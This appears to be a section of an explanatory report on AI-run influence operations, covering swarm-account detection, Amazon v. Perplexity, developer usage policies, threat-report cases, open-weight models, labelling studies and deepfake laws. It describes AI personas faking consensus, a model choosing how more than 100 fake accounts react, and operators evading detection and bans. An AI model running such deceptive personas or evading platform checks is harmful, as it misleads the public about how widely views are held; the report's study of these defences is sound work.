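The toll thread shows that removing most AI-run accounts can help even if some survive. If the platform removes 27 of the 30, visible support for scrapping the toll falls from 54% to about 42% (43 out of 103 comments), close to the true 40%. The toll's opponent needs 21 surviving accounts to create a false majority, so if the platform removes 90% of them, she has to start with about 210.

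If every account also costs $8 a month, her monthly bill rises from $168 to $1,680. In the national argument with 100,000 comments, a false majority needs slightly more than 20,000 surviving accounts, and the monthly bill rises from about $160,000 to $1.6 million. Costs of that size would put off many campaigners, but not a government that considers the issue important. The fee protects small forums least, because a false majority there needs fewer accounts.

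The calculation assumes that the operator doesn't learn from the accounts she loses. In practice, she can see which three survived and make the next thirty resemble them, much as the spammer on X kept changing methods. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that defenders test their detectors on AI agents released into a simulated social network. This should help mainly against tactics the defenders have already thought of.

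Constant monitoring could be especially useful against accounts that spend a long time building trust. If a detector has a 10% chance of catching such an account each month, the account has a 0.9¹² = 28% chance of lasting a year, and an operator who wants thirty trusted accounts after a year has to start with about 106. But real people go through the same repeated checks. If each person has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged each month, and the mistakes fall on people at random, 1 − 0.98¹² = 22% of people would be flagged at least once in a year. More likely, the detector would keep flagging the same people because they have unusual habits.

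Some proposals would leave accounts in place. Platforms could ignore likes from suspected swarm accounts when ranking posts, pay nothing for the views they attract and publish audited figures on bot traffic. They could also offer optional "AI shields", which label posts with a high swarm score and let each user hide them. A real person flagged by mistake would lose some of her audience but keep her account. She might never notice, so Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, and to allow for mistakes. They also warn that a swarm could manipulate the shields by reporting its opponents' posts as fake.

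They also propose answering a detected swarm with AI agents that post clearly labeled counter-arguments. They call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use such agents to drown out its critics, and they would allow it only under independent oversight.

### Can a platform exclude its users' own agents?

Some AI agents on a platform use a person's own account at her request rather than pretending to be someone else. The main American case on whether a website can refuse such an agent, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is about shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and against Amazon's terms.

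In its case over Perplexity's AI shopping assistant, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

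The decision depended on how the assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity.
2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step.
3. The customer's computer carries them out, so Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon's servers.

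Ninth Circuit judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity because it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's AI assistant as a tool. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation.

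The ruling concerns only a temporary ban and two hacking laws, so it gives nobody a general right to use an agent on a platform. The judges said the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website's servers directly. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A social media company could therefore still forbid agents and suspend the accounts that use them, as X threatens to. The reasoning would also do little to protect someone running a swarm, because she would be the person accessing the platform.

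Amazon has since turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. On 1 December a judge dismissed some of the new claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The case remains undecided.

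Contract claims could shift legal risk from the companies that make agents to the people who use them. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He worries that people might face serious liability for visiting a website without first checking its terms, though he accepts that server owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

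Amazon can also block AI agents without going to court. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showing Muse's users a message that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had complained about Muse not identifying itself while browsing. Evidently Amazon could still recognise Muse well enough to block it, but a shopping assistant from a large company is much easier to block than a swarm account designed to pass for a person.

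## Can AI developers stop their models from being used for propaganda?

AI developers can stop some propaganda by refusing requests and banning customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done both in response to influence operations from Russia, Iran and elsewhere. But developers have no control over open-weight models, which anyone can run. The cases OpenAI and Anthropic have published also suggest that an operation's reach depends more on who distributes its content than on who or what wrote it.

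### What a developer controls

Suppose the opponent of the bridge toll asks a chatbot for goose captions. The company that runs the chatbot can train the model to refuse, block the answer with separate software, or close her account. If she uses an AI agent, the company can also forbid her from having it post for her. Once she has copied the captions, the company can't control where they go.

Developers have one advantage over social media companies, which usually notice an operation when its posts are already circulating. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that an AI company may see the operators earlier, while they are still choosing targets and writing material.

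Developers also block whole countries. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. But the companies say operators in all three countries gained access by disguising their location.

### Rules about scale and rules about deception

The two companies set different limits. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers posts, comments, texts and personalised ads, and it applies to volunteers as well as official campaigns. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it set these restrictions to give the public more time to adapt to AI.

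Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits deception but has no general ban on campaign messages. Users may not use fake people, accounts or news outlets to mislead the public about "how widely a view is held", which closely matches the definition of synthetic consensus. They also may not hide who sponsors political content, or publish pages that pose as independent sources for chatbots to find, as researchers suspect the Pravda network of doing.

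Anthropic has relaxed some of its rules on political use. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content because users had complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. A further revision, effective 12 November 2026, removed the blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*.

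In a vote on the toll, the rules would work roughly like this:

| What a campaign wants from the model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Slogans for a speech | Allows | Allows |
| A different post for each neighbourhood, under the campaign's own name | Prohibits | Allows if truthful |
| A public chatbot that argues against the toll and discloses that it is an AI | Prohibits | Allows if truthful |
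| Comments from thirty invented residents | Prohibits | Prohibits |

OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled", so it is unclear whether forty goose captions would break its rule.

Neither company's rules on political content depend on whether a person approves it. OpenAI prohibits messages tailored to groups of voters even if a person reviews each one. Anthropic requires human review for some uses, such as medical advice, but not for political posts. Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do, and its guidance *Using agents according to our usage policy* forbids using agents to create fake likes and comments or automate influence operations.

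### What the companies have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that promoted political views for clients in several countries. Its operator gave more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook their own personas. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post, which comes close to running an AI swarm. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but engaging may mean only that a persona liked somebody's post. Nothing went viral, but the operator was promoting moderate views over a long period, so viral posts may be the wrong measure of its success.

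Anthropic's 2026 report covers nine more operations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, so a high grade doesn't mean anyone changed their mind. Of the eight operations Anthropic graded, seven fell in the bottom three categories. The exception was a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, which had a radio station to broadcast its scripts.

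Operations without such an outlet gained little from using AI to write. For example, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Most of the articles got little response.

OpenAI's most serious case, which it calls Dark Clark, also depended on other people's outlets. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. Polish media covered one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from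 entering the country. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, so they could have carried out much the same trick without it.

Those reports are also unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

AI probably helped more in Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time. The operation sent articles about the US-Iran conflict to small news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the US public broadcaster NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce text that legitimate outlets accepted. But one of the fake journalists posted in a section of the Daily Kos website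 that anyone can join and that staff don't review before publication.

Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* grades the operation's social media comments much lower than its articles. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described another operation that relied mainly on social media to promote a supposed research institute.

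| Operation | Accounts | What the model did | Audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial persona service (Anthropic) | Over 100 on social media | Wrote comments and chose when to react | Engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts | Not given |
| French advertising agency (Anthropic) | 1 Claude account; about 320 on X | Wrote and rewrote news articles | Little observable engagement | Two |
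| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic) | 1 Claude account; about 1,000 on X | Built software to target voters and run fake accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
| Central African radio (Anthropic) | 1 Claude account | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Listeners to daily broadcasts, number unknown | Four |
| Research institute (OpenAI) | Number not given | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low Three |
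| Dark Clark (CNA) | Not disclosed | Mostly wrote internal reports | News coverage and politicians' comments | Five |
| Bogus Bylines (Qazinform) | Not disclosed; 7 fake journalists | Polished and pitched articles, wrote comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four for articles, Two for comments |

An earlier Russian case comes close to a direct test of how much distribution matters. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network. According to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*, ChatGPT wrote seven tweets in response to a single prompt, and six X accounts posted them. The least-viewed tweet got 57 views and the most-viewed got more than 150,000. The smallest account had 827 followers and the largest had over 600,000. Some of the tweets may have been better than others, but differences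 in quality are unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold gap in views.

The companies have also caught attempts to fake a consensus. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and then the replies to them. The operation also used it to write comments criticizing a Taiwanese game, and then an article claiming the game had met a widespread backlash.

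OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. The operators probably worked for a private company that served provincial governments, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. But it acknowledged that Americans already had such concerns, and it found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond the operators' accounts.

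### How many operations do they miss?

Threat reports cover only operations that a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, so they aren't typical even of what it caught.

Operations that escape detection may be more competent than those that get caught. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. He also doubts that China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing the data-centre debate, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*.

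Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose Anthropic finds nine operations that use Claude, outside investigators find ten, and three are on both lists. The outsiders found a third of Anthropic's cases. If they also found a third of all cases, then:

*total operations = 9 × 10 / 3 = 30*

Together the two searches would have found 16 operations (9 + 10 − 3) and missed 14. But the method requires independent searches, and investigators share leads. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Sharing tips helps catch operations, but it makes the estimate unreliable. Clumsy operations are also likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimated total too low.

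Catching an operation does not necessarily end it. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Related efforts continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for rural voters.

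Refusals can still prevent particular harms. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have protected those people.

### Models that nobody can switch off

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of these controls. It can't see what people ask their own copies or close anyone's account, and anyone with a copy can retrain it. The British experiments showed that extra training can also make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

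Switching to an open-source model was already an obvious way around a developer's ban in 2024. That year, OpenAI barred a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, for a group supporting him. The group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

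The best-known evidence from outside the American companies' systems comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made their findings public in August 2025. The documents describe a system that would profile individuals from their online activity and use AI personas to send them tailored messages. The system reportedly used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. GoLaxy had also gathered information on 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied building a bot network.

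If the GoLaxy documents are genuine, they are strong evidence of what the company wanted to sell and what data it had collected. They also describe work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the company may have exaggerated its success. They don't establish that its personas ever contacted Americans or changed anyone's mind. The Malaysian election platform was marketed as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no sign that its content had spread to real communities.

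Nobody appears to have published figures on which AI models were used in influence operations in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic can report only on their own customers, so their reports would make commercial models look dominant even if most operations had moved to open-weight ones. Some operators combine several companies' products. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a group that returned after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier, and that also tried to make videos with other companies' tools.

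Operators keep coming back, which suggests that they find commercial models better or more convenient. Bans therefore hinder them, but probably less for short posts and memes than for software or polished articles, because an older open-weight model can write short posts and memes well enough.

### Should developers refuse mass persuasion?

A candidate may lawfully use AI to write a joke about an opponent or make an advertisement like the one with the Trojan horse, and a covert operation may send a model exactly the same request. The operator in Kenya used one template for both political tweets and retail brand marketing. The political tweets were deceptive because they were meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans.

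A developer often can't see that difference because it sees the text but not the account that will post it. Some operators reveal their intent. The man in Bangladesh named his program "fake_news_3.py", and the Kenyan operator told Claude to make the tweets look spontaneous. A more careful operator would leave out such clues. A developer can detect scale more easily because it can count requests, which is a practical argument for OpenAI's approach.

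Accuracy is another concern. In the British experiments, the most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. A campaign could therefore mislead thousands of voters without intending to, even if it was open about using AI. Anthropic prohibits false political information, but it can enforce that rule only if somebody notices that a claim is false. Developers can avoid this problem by having their models refuse to produce campaign messages in large numbers.

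The main argument against refusal is that it favours whoever has their own model. Suppose that in a debate about a toll, each side's AI messages would move opinion 0.4 points its way, so the effects cancel out. If the toll authority runs its own model and an opponent relies on ChatGPT, refusal stops only the opponent's messages, and opinion moves 0.4 points towards the toll. The opponent could run an open-weight model instead, but she would need the skill to set it up or the money to hire someone who can, and governments and large companies have both.

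Governments may also get terms that individual campaigners can't negotiate. Anthropic's policy lets it adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. This doesn't mean it has allowed any government to use Claude for propaganda.

Anthropic's focus on deception treats the two sides of the toll debate more equally, since both could use Claude openly and neither could use it to invent residents. It also targets the content that readers are least able to discount. But a well-funded campaign could still use Claude to send every voter a different truthful message, while its opponents could afford to reach only a few.

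## Do labels and laws on AI content reduce its influence?

Labels somewhat reduce the influence of AI content that deceives people about what is real. They seem to do little to weaken AI-written arguments, because readers who learned that an AI had written a message found it about as persuasive as other readers did. Most disclosure laws cover realistic fakes or hidden bots, so they require little or nothing of someone who posts an obviously unreal meme.

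### Labels on arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much participants changed their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

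The experiment could have missed a small effect. Gallegos and colleagues estimate that opinion moved 0.11 points further with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. A label might therefore remove up to about a fifth of the message's effect, but probably not half. Some people also learned nothing new from the label, since 31% of those who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message.

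The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may persuade people regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken AI text more when it sounds personal. In the bridge toll example, the label "written by AI" would not undermine an argument about the toll's revenue, but it would undermine a night nurse's complaint about the cost of getting home at 6 a.m., because it would reveal that the nurse does not exist. Labels should therefore work better against synthetic consensus than against arguments, though this experiment did not test messages from invented people.

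Warnings about persuasion may work better than labels identifying content as AI-made. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before talking with a chatbot that tried to change their views. The paper reports that the warning helps protect people from such persuasion. But a platform can't easily give this warning if it doesn't know that one of the speakers is an AI.

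### Labels on pictures and videos

A picture can seem to prove that something happened, so learning that AI made it may matter more. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans saw posts with misleading AI images that had circulated. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. In the first experiment, the label "manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post, whereas the Copenhagen experiments described earlier found a drop in engagement.

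Every image in those two American experiments was both AI-made and misleading, so distrusting a labelled image was always the right response. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic mixture in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asking 1,354 participants to judge true and false claims, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims with AI images. In Koltermann (2026), *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Höltervennhoff suggests that AI labels make people generally sceptical, and so more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

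*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, measured the side effect in 877 German Instagram users. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.054.

A small side effect can matter because it applies to many more images. Suppose a platform has 100 misleading images, of which AI made 16, as in the X data described earlier, and labels all 16. Adding up the changes across images, in standard deviations, gives:

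- *lower belief in the labelled images:* 16 × 0.27 = 4.3
- *higher belief in the other 84:* 84 × 0.054 = 4.5

The two roughly cancel out. The estimate is rough because the experiment labelled half of the AI images people saw, and labelling more or fewer might change the side effect. Trust in genuine news photographs would rise too, which is a benefit. But the calculation shows why a label that works on each AI image might not reduce how much misinformation people believe overall.

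A fake can also keep influencing people who believe the label on it. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional official admitting that he took a bribe. In their second experiment, participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 among people who saw a version with the confession obscured. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the 2.43 points that the video had added. Across three experiments, about half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

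One possible explanation is that participants treated the video as part of the fictional official's story, much as filmgoers judge a character by what he does on screen. But *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes similar results for politicians. Support for the targeted candidates fell even when viewers suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

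Warnings can discredit genuine evidence too. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a real video with a general reminder that deepfakes exist, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49. A politician caught on camera could exploit such doubts by claiming the recording is fake.

### When nobody hides the AI

Labels can only tell people something they don't already know, and many creators make their use of AI obvious. For Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, researchers interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan around the two countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Most of the people they interviewed who were trying to counter propaganda had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes, but they saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians into four types:

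| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the politician | *Soft fake*, such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | *Auth fake*, such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's permission |
| Attacks the politician | *Deep roast*, such as rivals' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | *Deepfake*, such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

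A label gives viewers new information mainly when the creators haven't already disclosed their use of AI. Creators sometimes disclose it with a watermark, but more often through a cartoonish style. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, said his team had deliberately made one image more cartoonish because "people who understand that narrative do not care whether the image is real".

Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people to see a politician in a certain way, and being open about using AI protected them. One influencer had become more careful after an arrest, and the founder of an AI company began adding watermarks after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress. The owner of a popular Instagram page said he would lose work if clients learned he had deceived people. Creators have reasons to call themselves honest, and the interviews did not measure whether the obvious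 fakes persuaded anyone. But the Lego videos and many of the midterm ads were just as openly artificial.

Labeling a meme as AI-made doesn't counter its ridicule of a politician, and it wouldn't stop a slogan from becoming familiar through repetition. The people Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan worried less about individual fakes than about floods of posts that crowd out other accounts of an event. Operators used AI to vary the wording of these posts, a method known as AIPasta. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a real consensus in such varied posts than in identical ones. A label on each post might weaken that impression, but operators are unlikely to add one because they use AI partly to avoid detection.

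### What the laws require

The four main sets of rules differ in whom they bind.

| Rule | Who must do what | Treatment of satire |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | AI companies must make chatbots disclose that they are AI and put machine-readable marks on AI content. Organisations and professionals must label deepfakes and some AI-written text. | Satirical deepfakes need a label, but it can be unobtrusive |
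| China's labelling rules (September 2025) | AI companies and platforms must label AI content visibly and in its metadata | No exemption |
| California's bot law (2019) | Anyone who uses a bot to mislead people about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote must disclose that it is a bot | No special treatment, because the law concerns the account and not the joke |
| Deepfake laws in about 30 US states | Duties vary. Some states require disclaimers in campaign ads and others restrict deceptive fakes. | Varies by state |

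Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act started on 2 August 2026, even though a law passed in July delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. Companies whose AI generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

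The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) show how much of the toll campaign the law would reach. The guidelines aren't binding, but they would probably apply like this:

- *A campaign group posts a realistic AI video of the mayor.* The group must label it. If the video is evidently satirical, the label can be one that doesn't spoil the joke.
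- *A resident makes the same video in her free time and posts it.* She doesn't have to label it, because Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The company behind the AI tool must still mark the file.
- *The group posts the goose.* It probably needs no label. The guidelines exclude unreal scenes that can't mislead anyone, such as mice arguing about cheese. The caption "Exact change only" is also too slight to count as informing the public.
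- *A volunteer glances at two hundred AI-written posts about the toll's finances and approves them.* The posts need labels. The law exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, but the review must at least include checking the facts.
- *An AI-run "night nurse" argues with residents.* The account must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

The last of these duties would expose a swarm of AI-run accounts if its operator obeyed it. Honest campaigns will comply, but an operator who invented thirty residents to deceive people has every reason not to. The law covers foreigners who post deepfakes publicly, but a fine would do little to deter an anonymous group in Tehran. The Lego videos probably wouldn't count as deepfakes anyway, since nobody would mistake a Lego figure of Trump for the real man.

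Article 50 does not require platforms that only host other people's AI content to label it, though the European Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominently marking deepfakes as one of the measures very large platforms may take to reduce risks. China puts more responsibility on platforms and, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues, also penalises people who remove labels or mark human-made content as AI-made.

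Finding the content to label is difficult everywhere. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that most social media platforms rely on users to declare realistic AI content. Several also read metadata that records which tool made a file, but taking a screenshot removes it.

The United States has no federal labelling law. Two bills introduced in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. NHPR reports that roughly 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, but not all of them require disclaimers. California passed an AI Transparency Act in 2024, which requires disclosures for AI-made images, audio and video.

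### The free-speech objection

American courts have limited what states can do about political deepfakes. The best-known case is *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI imitation of her voice calls her a "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such manipulation should be illegal. That September, Newsom signed two laws on political deepfakes, and Kohls challenged them in federal court.

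One law, AB 2839, barred people from maliciously distributing deceptive AI content about candidates and elections in the months around a vote. It allowed parody only with a disclaimer at least as large as any other text in the video. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content.

California argued that it had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deception. It also pointed out that AB 2839 covered only people who knew their content was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The best argument for acting in advance is that a convincing fake released days before a vote can mislead voters before anyone corrects it.

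Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks but found the law far too broad, because it covered content merely likely to harm a candidate's prospects. Defamation law already lets people sue over damaging falsehoods, and he thought opponents should generally answer false political speech with more speech. The compulsory disclaimer would also have filled the screen in Kohls's video and ruined the parody. Mendez struck down AB 2655, ruling that Section 230 overrode its requirements. That federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

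A narrower law may be easier to defend. Minnesota's law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, which leaves out most memes. In January 2025 a federal judge there refused Kohls's request to block it, partly because his labelled parodies fell outside the law, so he did not risk prosecution for them.

In the bribery experiment, a warning left more than a third of the deepfake's influence in place, so answering a fake with more speech may not fully repair the damage. This strengthens the argument for banning the most deceptive fakes. But it weakens the argument for compulsory labels, which would make satirists spoil their jokes for a modest benefit, or for none if viewers already know the video is fake.

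### Limiting reach and payment

Platforms can also leave AI content up but show it to fewer people or stop paying for it. Social Media Today lists several such limits. Snapchat said it would no longer recommend videos made wholly by AI in Spotlight, its feed of short clips. Pinterest lets users choose to see less AI content. X has restricted payments for deepfakes, and YouTube has restricted them for AI copies of other creators' work. TikTok has expanded its labels for AI content.

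No platform appears to have published evidence that these limits reduce AI content's influence. But the earlier goose example, in which each post got 50 views and every share created a new post, suggests that reducing reach could be powerful. If the platform shows each post to fewer people, each post also leads to fewer new posts, so the reductions compound. The table gives the total views from one initial post.

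| Views per post | Average goose (1.2% of viewers share it) | Best of 100 geese (1.95% share it) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no limit) | 125 | 2,000 |
| 45 (10% fewer) | 98 | 367 |
| 25 (50% fewer) | 36 | 49 |

Cutting reach by 10% reduces the best goose meme's views by 82%, but the average one's by only 22%. Reducing reach, even slightly, therefore works best against the content that spreads most. This assumes that the platform recognises every copy and that people don't share the meme elsewhere, such as in private messages.

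Deleting a post stops that copy completely, but people can repost the content, as they did with the Lego videos. Quietly reducing a post's reach gives journalists less to write about. It also does less harm when the platform makes a mistake, because a hand-drawn goose wrongly flagged as AI-made stays online. But its creator may never learn why fewer people saw it, which makes the decision hard to appeal. Platforms that reduce the reach of political jokes should tell users when they do it.

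Withholding payment does not restrict speech, but it removes one reason to mass-produce content. Daepp and colleagues describe content farms that build audiences to earn advertising money or to sell to people who want to spread their own messages. Losing the advertising money might put some of these farms out of business, leaving propagandists with fewer audiences to buy. It would not deter campaigns that pay to spread their messages, as the midterm advertisers did.

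These limits also require platforms to decide which AI content is unwanted. Daniel Romero, who studies social networks at the University of Michigan, argues that removing all AI content would be wrong because people also use AI to make valuable contributions, whereas users may gain nothing from spam (Hindi, 2026, *Romero*). A platform could instead limit accounts that post hundreds of near-identical items a day, whether or not AI made them. This would restrict some AIPasta without affecting a resident who posts one AI-made goose meme.

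American platforms have more freedom to make such choices than governments do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects how a platform selects and ranks the posts in its feeds. A state law ordering platforms to bury AI jokes about politicians would face much the same objections as California's.
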